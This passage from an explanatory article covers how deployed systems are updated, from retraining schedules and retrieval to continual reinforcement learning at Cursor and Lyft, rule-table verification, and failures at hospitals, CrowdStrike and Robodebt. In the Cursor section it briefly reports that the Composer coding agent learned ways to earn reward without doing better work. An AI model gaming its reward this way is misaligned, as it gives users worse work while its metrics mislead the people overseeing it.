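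*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the timing as a trade-off between the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's likely future performance. A simplified calculation shows how these interact. Suppose that retraining costs K, and that the daily cost of mistakes starts at zero and grows by c each day until the next retraining. If the company retrains every T days, its average daily cost is roughly

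K ÷ T + c × T ÷ 2,

which is lowest when T = √(2K ÷ c). With K = $2,000 and c = $10, the best interval is 20 days, at an average of $200 a day. Retraining every day would cost about $2,005 a day, and retraining every 100 days about $520. A model that works well for a year and then breaks down suddenly doesn't fit this formula, and a company that follows a fixed timetable would pay for months of unnecessary retraining and might still react too late.

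*An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (2024) compared retraining at regular intervals, retraining after detecting drift, and storing old models to reuse when similar data returns. Regular retraining took on average 8.7 times as much time and money as reuse, and retraining after detected drift took 1.13 times as much, with comparable performance. Most of the saving therefore came from not retraining when nothing had changed. Reuse relies on patterns that recur, such as seasons, so stored models would not have helped the clinic when it first added a second room.

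Updates can also require more computation over time. *Adapting to Change* (2025), which compares ways of updating models of how buildings heat and cool, found that training time grew with every update for methods that kept all the past data but stayed level for methods that stored a fixed amount. The problem is much larger for language models, which developers have to retrain on the old material as well as the new, according to Transformer. A technique called low-rank adaptation uses less computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. It works for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

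Frequent retraining is at least practical in factories. Bosch retrains its algorithms every week at a test bench for anti-lock brake systems in Immenstadt, where they help separate relevant error messages from irrelevant ones. The company credits the retraining with constant improvement, but it is describing its own product.

### Changing the text around the model

A frozen language model can give a new answer if its prompt contains new text. The company assistant from the first section works this way. A search program ranks the company's documents against the question, for example by counting shared words and giving rare words more weight. It then copies the best matches into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If somebody adds a new travel policy but leaves the old one in the folder, the search may pick the old one. The search may also miss a document that mentions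 only "hotels" when somebody asks about "accommodation".

Chatbots that appear to remember their users rely on a similar arrangement. Transformer describes how Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, keeps information from earlier chats in a separate database, which it can consult like an attached file. Deleting an entry from the database removes the apparent memory, because the information was never in the weights.

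Other kinds of model can use stored examples in the same way. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection* proposes letting quality engineers correct a detector that stores small patches of images of normal products. The detector flags a new image if part of it is too far from every stored patch. Suppose for simplicity that one number describes each patch, the store holds 10 and 12, and the limit is 3. A harmless new variant measures 16, which is 4 away from the nearest patch, so the detector flags it. The engineer adds 16 to the store, and the detector accepts the variant from then on, without retraining. But the detector now also accepts a real defect that measures 18, which it would have flagged before the correction, because 18 is only 2 away from 16.

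### Learning from feedback with frozen weights

*Learning on the Job* tested how much stored notes can help a language-model agent whose weights never change. The agent answered simulated bank customers in 97 tasks and could search about 700 policy documents. A task counted as solved only if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. The agent attempted each task four times, each time in a new conversation.

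In one version of the experiment, the agent received only a verdict of right or wrong after each conversation. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The agent then wrote a note of the form "WHEN this situation arises, THEN do this", which it could look up in later conversations. The researchers tested two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, and also gave each model the other's finished notes.

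| Model and notes | Average success over four attempts | Tasks solved at least once, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no notes | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, notes from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, notes from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large, Claude's notes | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no notes | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, notes from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
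| Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 46 |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, while the version without notes solved about the same number each time. Each model also did better with the other's notes than with no notes.

The researchers' results are good evidence that the agent learns from a problem that comes back, but they leave open how much the notes help with a new one. By the time the agent reached the later tasks, its store already held lessons from many earlier ones, yet it succeeded on first attempts no more often than it did without notes. The researchers suggest that this is because the tasks had little in common. One objection to the results is that the agent simply stored the answers. The researchers reply that the simulated customer varied from one conversation to the next, and that each note described a situation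 the agent had to recognise. The test with swapped notes doesn't rule out stored answers, because it used the same 97 tasks.

The feedback was also free of errors, which a real bank could not count on. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each version once.

The notes have many of the features described in earlier sections. They are readable if-then records stored outside the model, so a person can correct or delete one, or give the whole set to a different model, as the researchers did. They also need maintenance, so the memory system merges duplicates, removes decayed notes and tries to reconcile conflicts. The agent is told not to weaken a note marked as verified, much like the protected core in screened revision, but the bank's own documents take precedence if they conflict with a note.

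However, a frozen language model follows such rules less reliably than XCON's inference engine did. OPS found every rule whose conditions matched, whereas the agent has to start a search, find the right note and then follow it. Mistral Large failed about a third of the time on its next attempt at a task it had solved with the help of corrections.

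## Reinforcement-learning agents that keep learning in use

The bank agent improved by writing notes while its weights stayed frozen, but a reinforcement-learning agent can change its policy directly. It observes a situation, acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its weights to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. Then it acts again with the adjusted policy.

A reward carries less information than the recorded waits that trained the clinic's model. A recorded wait is the right answer, but a reward measures only the action the agent took. The agent has to try another action to find out what reward it brings.

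An agent could keep learning through this loop after release, but learning usually ends there. Behdin and colleagues list famous agents whose developers froze their policies before use. TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and then competed with a fixed policy. AlphaGo did the same at Go, OpenAI Five at the video game Dota 2, and GT Sophy at simulated car racing. Engineers also froze the policies that steered stratospheric balloons and controlled the plasma in experimental fusion reactors. Fixed policies suited these tasks because the tasks were stable, easy to simulate, or too short for much to change.

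### Agents that never settle

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) call a reinforcement-learning problem continual if "the best agents never stop learning". To make this exact, they start with a set of policies called a basis, such as those given by all possible settings of a neural network's weights. A learning rule picks one policy from the basis after each new experience. A continual learning agent never settles permanently on one policy, and a problem is continual if all the best agents for it are continual learning agents.

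The definition depends on the choice of basis. Suppose a coding assistant shows suggestions in program files and stays silent in text files. If the basis contains only "always suggest" and "never suggest", the assistant keeps switching between them as the programmer changes files. If it also contains "suggest in program files only", the assistant settled on that long ago. Abel and colleagues accept this but argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because designers can only build networks of a certain size and train them by certain methods. They also prove that no procedure can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent might settle.

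Abel and colleagues illustrate their definition of continual reinforcement learning with an agent in a grid of walls and rewards. At each step, the layout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching among ten versions, each with its own best policy. One agent used a constant step size of 0.1, and another gradually reduced its step size to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more reward on average. Abel and colleagues call this unsurprising, since no single policy is best for all ten layouts.

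### When a suggestion stops paying

Cursor is a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and may display it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified reward for it: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

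0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Suggesting therefore pays only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Suppose programmers accept 60% of suggestions for a popular code library, so each suggestion earns 0.35 on average. The library's authors then rename its commands, and acceptance falls to 20%. Each suggestion now loses 0.05. Three programs start with an estimate of 0.60 and show 20 more suggestions, of which programmers accept four on average. The first program's estimate is frozen. The second averages the 20 new results with 100 earlier ones. The third uses the kind of correction that trained the toy spam filter, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0:

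new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (result − old estimate)

| Program | Expected estimate after 20 suggestions | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen estimate | 0.60 | Keeps suggesting |
| Average of 100 earlier and 20 new results | (60 + 4) ÷ 120 = 0.53 | Keeps suggesting |
| Estimate moved by one tenth of each error | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.249 | Stops suggesting |

The averaging program would need about 700 new suggestions to get down to 0.25, because the old results still count as much as the new ones.

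Fast correction also makes the third program sensitive to bad luck. Even if acceptance had stayed at 60%, nine rejections in a row would have pushed its estimate below 0.25. The chance of that in any given nine suggestions is about 1 in 3,800. With corrections of one half, two rejections in a row would be enough, and any given two suggestions have a 16% chance of both being rejected.

Once the third program stops suggesting, it receives no more feedback. If a new version of the library restores the old commands and acceptance returns to 60%, the program's estimate stays at 0.249. The program therefore has to make a suggestion occasionally even when its estimate predicts a loss, which researchers call exploration. Each trial loses 0.05 on average while acceptance is low. When acceptance recovers, a single accepted suggestion raises the estimate from 0.249 to about 0.32, and the program starts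 suggesting again. A chance acceptance has the same effect even if the acceptance rate is still low, and the program then has to learn to stop again.

Exploration can have worse consequences than a small loss of reward. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) discusses health apps that adapt the timing and content of their prompts to the user. A person who finds the prompts annoying may delete the app, and the agent then gets no further feedback from her.

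### Learning straight from rewards

Tab doesn't keep an explicit estimate like the one in the example. Cursor could have trained a separate program to predict acceptance and hide weak suggestions. Jain describes a finding from 2022 that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a filter of this kind, with 11 inputs and a cut-off of 15%. Cursor chose to change the Tab model itself with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the weights directly from rewards:

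∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation (the state of the programmer's code) and a for the action. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the policy takes that action, R is the reward, and J is the average reward. ∇ log π gives the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes the update favour actions that earned a positive reward and disfavour those that earned a negative one. E means the average over the situations that arise and the actions the current policy takes in them.

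A policy with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose it displays a suggestion with probability q, and q rises with the weight along the standard S-shaped logistic curve. For a displayed suggestion, ∇ log π is then 1 − q. If q is 0.5, an acceptance contributes 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 to the gradient, a rejection contributes −0.125, and silence contributes nothing. The average over many situations is

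q × (1 − q) × (p − 0.25).

The weight rises when p is above 25% and falls when p is below it, although the program never calculates p. The formula also has an exploration problem, because the gradient approaches zero as q does, so a policy that almost never shows a suggestion learns very little.

The policy gradient is an average over actions from the current policy, so the data have to come from that policy too. After an update, the old log contains reactions to suggestions that the model may no longer make.

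Engineers can partly correct for this by giving each logged action a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy showed a suggestion with probability 0.1 and the new one shows it with probability 0.5, each logged example counts five times. But if the old probability was 0.001, each example counts 500 times, so one lucky acceptance can dominate the update. Engineers may therefore cap these weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that YouTube reported that a live metric worsened by 0.5% when it loosened its cap. Weighting cannot help with suggestions the old policy never made, because the log contains no reactions to them.

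### Cursor's releases

Cursor gets fresh data by releasing each new version to users and recording their reactions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so data arrive quickly. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Unlike Jain's example, Tab's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

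Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and they would still accept about 25, but rejections would fall from 75 to about 54. If so, programmers gained mainly from fewer interruptions, which is what the reward encourages.

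Cursor measured these results itself, and Jain does not describe the test. Cursor compared the new model with the previous one. To test whether frequent updates keep Tab from going out of date, it would need to compare Tab with a copy of the new model that received no further updates.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. These can reproduce the computer well, but it is much harder to reproduce the person who gives the agent instructions and reacts to its work. Training the agent on real use avoids the need to simulate that person.

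In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, from users' sessions with the current version. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards and uses them to calculate a change to all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good. The whole cycle takes about five hours. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch even when the data is fresh.

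In a test that gave different users different versions, the company improved Composer 1.5 on three measures:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit remains in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

These gains are small, and the figures again come from the company itself. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how long the test ran. They also report that Composer learned ways to earn reward without doing better work.

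Cursor still retrains its models in the ordinary way. On the company's own benchmark, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3, though such scores can't be compared directly with changes in users' behaviour. Techzine's *Cursor launches Composer 2 with state-of-the-art coding* attributes the gain to better initial training and reinforcement learning on long coding tasks. Cursor attributes Composer 2.5's improvement to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company also ships an improved version several times a day, so it uses live learning alongside new training runs.

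### Matching drivers and riders at Lyft

Lyft's ride-hailing system updates its estimates while it is running, without a new release. Every few seconds, it gathers the open requests and available drivers and matches them as a group. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) shows the benefit of group matching with an example of two riders. Sending the nearest free driver to each rider in turn takes 12 minutes of driving to pickups, while the best joint match takes 8. The system scores every possible driver-rider pair and chooses the matches with the highest total score.

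In 2021, Lyft began to use reinforcement learning to set those scores. The learner estimates V(s), the money a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver starts in Oakland at 7 am and earns $300 before logging off, and another earns $150, the value of that starting point is $225. After each match, the learner corrects the value:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × (r + γᵈ × V(s′) − V(s))

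Here r is the fare, s′ the destination, d the length of the trip and α the step size. The factor γ makes later earnings count for less. For simplicity, γ is 1 and α is 0.1 in this example. A $45 trip takes the Oakland driver to San Francisco, where the value is $200. The fare and San Francisco's value add up to $245, $20 more than the $225 estimate for Oakland, so Oakland's value rises by $2 to $227. If a driver waits without a fare, r is 0, and the value usually falls a little.

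These values change how the program ranks trips. Suppose a driver is at a spot worth $200. A $20 trip to an airport that is short of drivers, where the value is $230, scores $20 + $30 = $50. A $25 trip to a suburb where the value is $180 scores $25 − $20 = $5. The program therefore ranks the airport trip higher, despite its lower fare.

Earlier ride-hailing systems also used learned values, but they typically calculated them from past data and left them fixed for a long period, such as a week. Fixed values can reflect regular patterns, such as busy Saturday nights, but can't adjust to an unanticipated event, such as a concert. Azagirre and colleagues show that Lyft's values for Miami in the week of New Year's Eve started close to the previous week's, rose above them when demand increased and drivers became scarce, and converged with them again in the last two days.

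The Lyft team represented the values as weighted sums of factors such as the zone, the time and the type of vehicle. They rejected deep neural networks as too opaque for such a critical service. The learner only sets the scores, and an ordinary optimisation program still chooses the matches. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that other companies also typically let a learner control one narrow part of an existing system.

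Lyft tested the method by switching whole regions back and forth between the old and new methods, partly at random. Splitting riders into two groups would not have worked because both groups would have shared the same drivers. If the new method moved drivers to better places, riders on the old method would have benefited too. Most measures took two to three hours to settle, so each period had to last more than four hours, and Lyft discarded the data around each switch. The test ran for about a month in 2021, across all of Lyft's regions.

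| Measure | Change with the new method |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Cancellations by riders | −3% |
| Rides with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Revenue | Over $30 million more a year |

Lyft's test is stronger than the ones Cursor describes, because Lyft explains the design and tested whole markets. But Lyft was studying its own product, and the revenue figure comes from its internal models.

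The new method also introduced two changes at once, taking account of where a trip would leave the driver and learning during use. Behdin and colleagues present the gains as a benefit of continual learning, but values that Lyft calculated once a week might have produced much of the improvement. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because it had no third group with fixed values.

### The case for never stopping

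Behdin and colleagues argue that many more systems should work like Lyft's. They use the term "measurable deployment" for cases where an agent has limited capacity or resources but receives a reliable reward. The real world is too complex for such an agent to represent fully, so even its best available policy will be wrong in some situations. The reward measures how well the policy does in the situations the agent actually meets. An agent that ignores this information will do worse than one that uses it, so the best agents never stop learning.

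A robot control policy that works in simulation may fail on a real machine because the friction, weight or camera image is slightly different. Better methods have cut the real-world practice needed for one grasping task from 580,000 attempts to 5,000, but the robot's joints keep wearing out after training ends.

The rusting pendulum is their own experiment on wear. A rod hangs from a hinge, and the agent has to swing it upright and keep it there by applying a twisting force. The reward at each step is

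r = −(angle² + 0.1 × speed² + 0.001 × force²),

where the angle is measured from upright in radians. A perfectly still, upright rod earns 0, and a rod hanging straight down earns about −9.9. Behdin and colleagues added friction that grows faster and faster, so a push that once raised the rod becomes too weak. One agent kept learning for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning.

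With an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the learner. With the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse as friction increased, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

The experiment shows how a fixed policy can fall behind, but its conditions favour the agent that keeps learning. The agent gets an exact reward at every step, and a failed swing damages nothing. The gap also depends on the 30,000-step interval between copies, since with more frequent copies, each would have faced a smaller change in friction. Behdin and colleagues note that tuning the learning rate might reduce the gap.

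### When the reward is missing or wrong

Many deployed agents get no usable reward. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its manufacturer can measure every result in a factory, but feedback in a home is sporadic. A worn sensor can also send false readings, which would teach the agent the wrong behavior.

They accept that an agent without any reward has nothing to learn from, and limit their claim to systems with a signal that people can trust. They consider delay less of an obstacle, because an agent can sometimes learn from the values of the situations it passes through. Lyft's learner, for example, corrects its estimate of Oakland's value after one trip instead of waiting for the driver to log off. Composer currently gets feedback within about an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to become rarer as tasks get longer, but also clearer,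 because users will judge a finished result.

Getting trustworthy feedback is harder than getting feedback at all. Behdin and colleagues count clicks, revenue and acceptance rates as reliable feedback. But the simple reward for Tab is still 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion that contains a hidden bug. These measures accurately record what users did, which may differ from what the designers wanted.

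A similar problem arises when goals change. Behdin and colleagues suggest that a continual learner might adapt to new safety rules without full retraining, but someone first has to build those rules into the reward, much as a knowledge engineer would add them to a rule base. A new law doesn't automatically change the number of clicks or acceptances that an agent is rewarded for.

### When retraining is enough

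Periodic retraining also lets a system adapt to a changing world, but only at the times engineers choose. Behdin and colleagues object to this limit.

How much that matters depends on how often the world changes. Suppose the coding assistant shows 1,000 suggestions a day, and one morning acceptance falls from 60% to 20%. If retraining fixes the problem that night, the model loses at most 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 points of reward. The continual learner stops showing suggestions after about 20 and loses about 1 point. A normal day earns 350 points, so nightly retraining is good enough if this happens once a year. If acceptance changes every few hours, each new version will be out of date by morning.

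Some companies prefer retraining because a learner's mistakes in live use would be expensive. Meta trains its policy for bidding in advertising auctions offline, on logged data, with a deliberately cautious method. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* describes a way to combine retraining with learning in use. An agent keeps learning while it is in use, and researchers study the data it has collected to design its successor.

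The practical advice from Behdin and colleagues is narrower than their thesis. They recommend continual learning when a system still receives a reward, its performance falls without intervention, and retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. A company whose retraining is cheap, timely and sufficient would not meet the third condition, even if its system met their definition of measurable deployment.

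### Tasks that stay the same

Some tasks don't need further learning. Researchers solved checkers in 2007, and the resulting program can't improve its play by learning. Behdin and colleagues accept this case but warn that a task can look more stable than it is. A factory robot may repeat one movement for years while its joints slowly wear and its accuracy drifts.

Continuing to learn sometimes helps even when the world is stable. Sutton, Koop and Silver described a simple problem with fixed rules in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), on which an agent that kept adjusting did better than any agent that settled on a fixed solution. They found the same advantage in a program that played Go.

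An agent with a limited view of its task can benefit in this way. Suppose the coding assistant has only one acceptance estimate for all files. Every morning the programmer writes code and accepts 60% of suggestions, and every afternoon she writes documentation and accepts 20%. This daily pattern never changes. If the estimate settled at the average of 40%, the assistant would keep making suggestions all afternoon, losing reward on average. If the estimate followed recent results, the assistant would soon stop, and a few trial suggestions the next morning would lead it to resume.

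If the assistant received the file type as an input, this would be unnecessary. It could keep two fixed estimates, 60% for code and 20% for documentation, and act correctly from the first suggestion of each session.

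## Safety of fixed rules: what can be checked and how they fail

Fixed rules give the same answer to the same facts until someone edits them, so a tester can reproduce any mistake they find, and a fix that works once keeps working. A coding assistant that keeps learning may handle the same file differently next week, so passing a test today is only weak evidence that it will pass next week. A frozen model can be as repeatable as fixed rules, but written rules also let people trace a decision to the rule that produced it, and a program can sometimes prove that a whole set of rules has a certain property.

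### Eight patients, four rules

One example is a small decision table that determines whether a doctor's screen suggests a thyroid test. It uses three yes-or-no conditions: whether the patient has taken amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid, for at least a year; whether she has had a thyroid test in the past year; and whether she has symptoms of thyroid disease.

- Rule 1: IF she is on the drug and has had no recent test, THEN suggest a test.
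- Rule 2: IF she is on the drug and has symptoms, THEN suggest a test.
- Rule 3: IF she has had a recent test, THEN don't suggest one.
- Rule 4: IF she is not on the drug and has no symptoms, THEN don't suggest one.

The rules look sensible one at a time. Three conditions allow only eight kinds of patient, so it is easy to check them all.

| Case | On the drug | Recent test | Symptoms | Matching rules | Result |
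|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 and 3 | Conflict |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 3 | No test |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 1 and 2 | Test |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | 1 | Test |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | No test |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | 3 and 4 | No test |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | None | Gap |
| 8 | No | No | No | 4 | No test |

In case 1, rule 2 suggests a test and rule 3 excludes it. In case 7, a patient has symptoms and no recent test, but no rule covers her, so her doctor's screen stays blank, as it would if a rule had excluded a test.

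*Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) defines these checks for DMN, a standard format that businesses use. Whether an overlap counts as an error depends on the table's policy. If the policy allows only one matching rule per case, cases 1, 3 and 6 are all errors. If overlapping rules only have to agree, only case 1 is an error. If the rules have priorities, the highest-ranked match decides, so case 1 is no longer a conflict. The check is then for rules that never decide a case because a higher-ranked rule always matches too.

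That last check can miss a useless rule. Suppose the hospital ranks the rules 3, 1, 2, 4. Rule 3 now decides case 1 and rule 1 decides case 3, so rule 2 never decides a case. The ranking still passes, because Calvanese and colleagues' definition compares two rules at a time, and neither rule 3 nor rule 1 covers both of rule 2's cases. Yet a patient on the drug who develops symptoms after a recent test gets no suggestion.

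### When the list gets too long

Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases, so n conditions give 2ⁿ cases. A computer that checks a million cases a second needs about one second for 20 conditions and more than 36,000 years for 60. Numerical inputs, such as income, have too many possible values to list.

Calvanese and colleagues avoid the list by treating each rule as a box. In a loan table with two columns, income and loan size, each rule is a rectangle. Two rectangles that overlap may conflict, and any uncovered area is a gap. The program moves a line along the income axis, stopping wherever a rectangle starts or ends, and at each stop compares the loan sizes of the rules it crosses. With more columns, it repeats the procedure for each one.

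To test this, they trained decision trees on 235,629 real loans and turned each path through a tree into a rule. They then widened or narrowed a condition in a tenth of the rules to create overlaps and gaps. The largest table had 1,496 rules and seven columns. On a single processor core, the program found that table's gaps in 18 seconds and its overlaps in 31 seconds. These rules came from data, so the checks depend on how a system stores its knowledge, not on who wrote it.

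A decision table gives its answer in one step, but in a program like XCON each rule changes the facts that the next rule uses, so checking each table separately would not show what a chain of a thousand steps does.

A proof also covers only the properties stated in its specification. A table whose only rule is "never suggest a test" has no gaps or conflicts, but it fails to suggest tests that are needed. Before anyone can prove that a table suggests the right tests, somebody has to define "right", and the proof can't correct a mistake in that definition.

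The proof depends on a model of the world too. There are eight cases only if every answer is yes or no. If an answer can also be blank in a patient's record, there are 3³ = 27 cases, and the check above covered only 8. The proof also assumes that the program can identify who is taking amiodarone.

### An alert for a drug with a new number

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a real alert much like rule 1. In February 2013, a researcher demonstrating it found that it did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital's internal code for amiodarone had changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009, but the rule still checked for 40.

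The failure was hard to see because it developed slowly. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but the alert wasn't due until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell as new patients replaced old ones.

In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated this failure, then graphed the daily counts of all 201 active alerts to look for others. They estimated the effects by fitting a trend to the normal periods, allowing for weekends, and comparing it with the actual counts.

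| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed but the rule didn't | More than three years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added conditions on sex and smoking, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade tidied the code that processed them | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
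| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for heart patients | A separate service reported that no drug belonged to the antiplatelet class | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The figures are numbers of alerts, and one patient can set off the same alert many times, so the number of patients affected was much smaller. Wright and colleagues don't report how many patients were harmed.

Users reported the extra alerts almost immediately. One such alert, after the upgrade, recommended a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. The two failures that removed alerts lasted longest because doctors had nothing to report when a reminder didn't appear.

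A logical check would have caught the lead-test failure. Calvanese and colleagues' definition of a correct table requires each condition to match at least one allowed value, but the new conditions listed no values to match, so they were false for every child. The amiodarone rule would probably have passed the same check, because the value 40 was still in the records of older patients.

### Which version of the rule?

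The lead-test failure also shows that a past decision can be hard to trace. Knowledge engineers at the hospital had to record every edit by hand in a separate database, but it had no entry for this rule since 2006. The investigators found an automatic log that few people knew about, but a software fault had made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of changes. They finally had backup tapes restored from before and after the failure and compared the two versions of the rule, but they never learned why anyone had added the conditions. To explain an old decision, a hospital needs both readable rules and a reliable history of how they changed.

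Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of these, 27 reported at least one such malfunction, and 19 reported at least one a year. Users' reports had uncovered malfunctions at 24 of the 29 sites, and routine testing had done so at nine. None of the officers was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents came from a professional mailing list, so the survey can't be used to estimate a national rate, but it makes it unlikely that the Boston hospital was unusual.

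Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) covers 68 cases from 14 American sites. The most common causes were mistakes in building rules and in designing them, followed by new codes that nobody had added to the rules. For example, one centre added Equetro, a new brand of an existing drug, to its list of medicines but not to the rule that reminded doctors to check the drug's level in the blood. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving the way a patient takes a drug. For instance, a rule meant for tablets might also react to a cream.

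In all these cases, something in the software or the rules was wrong, but a rule can also go out of date while working as its builders intended. A Mayo Clinic alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. In April 2023, staff began dismissing it much more often, around when the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports that technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software.

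The end of masking is only part of the explanation. Most of the dismissals came from one site, where many nurses were new and felt that monitoring infection control wasn't their job. The researchers recommended sending the alert silently to infection-control staff.

### Learning from an alert that never appeared

A system that learned from doctors' responses to alerts could not have corrected the amiodarone rule, because it would have received no responses for the patients the rule missed. Cursor's Tab likewise gets no feedback when it stops making suggestions. To correct the amiodarone rule, the system would have needed records of every patient on the drug, including those without an alert, along with later thyroid tests. It might then have connected code 7099 with thyroid disease, but only after patients had developed the disease.

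The lead alert's failure could have removed the data needed to detect it, because a child has no result if the doctor doesn't order a test without a reminder. The reminders for three-year-olds still worked, so a learner might have detected high lead levels a year later. Counting alerts would have revealed the failure sooner, since the count for two-year-olds fell to zero while alerts for other ages continued. Counting is less useful for the amiodarone alert, whose count fell gradually and never reached zero.

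Dismissals are easier to collect, but they are ambiguous. At the Mayo Clinic, staff dismissed 98% of the alerts asking nurses to act on a patient's risk of suicide. The clinic's experts blamed the alert's design, because a diagnosis such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list could set it off. A machine learning system that treated dismissals as proof that an alert is useless would hide this one, although the clinic might need a better version of it.

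### The twenty-first input

CrowdStrike's software monitors computers for signs of attack, using both machine-learning models and matching rules that engineers write by hand. The company can send out new rules without changing the program, so it can respond quickly to new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, it sent out two new rules that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far greater than that share suggests, because many of the computers ran critical services.

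CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because all the test rules and early live rules had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard accepts anything, so the program never had to read that input.

One of the July rules required a particular value in a 21st input. When the program tried to read that input, it went past the end of its list in memory and crashed the computer.

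CrowdStrike had checked the new rules before sending them. Its validator passed them because they matched the written definition, which also had 21 inputs, but that definition didn't match the program that would run the rules. Microsoft's certification tests also missed the fault because they cover each new version of the program with the rule files available at the time, and these rules came later.

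Since the crash, CrowdStrike has added a build-time check that the number of inputs matches. It now tests every field with something other than a wildcard. It also releases new rules to a small group first and waits for data from those machines before releasing them more widely.

The important outcome was whether a computer kept running after the update. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to 85,000 computers, 1% of those that crashed, a sudden drop in the number still reporting would have been enough reason to stop the release. This check requires only a count and a delay between groups, not a learning algorithm. However, the delay means that customers in later groups wait longer for protection against a new attack.

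Learning on each customer's computer would not have prevented the crash. The software would have had to keep running despite the faulty rule to learn from it, and data on which attacks the software caught would have contained no warning of the crash.

### A year's income divided by 26

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the scheme took each person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with their fortnightly reports. If the figures differed, it automatically raised a debt.

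Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The formula spreads her yearly income of $26,000 evenly, at $1,000 a fortnight. If that income would reduce her benefit by $450 a fortnight, the scheme claims 13 × $450 = $5,850 from her, although she owes nothing.

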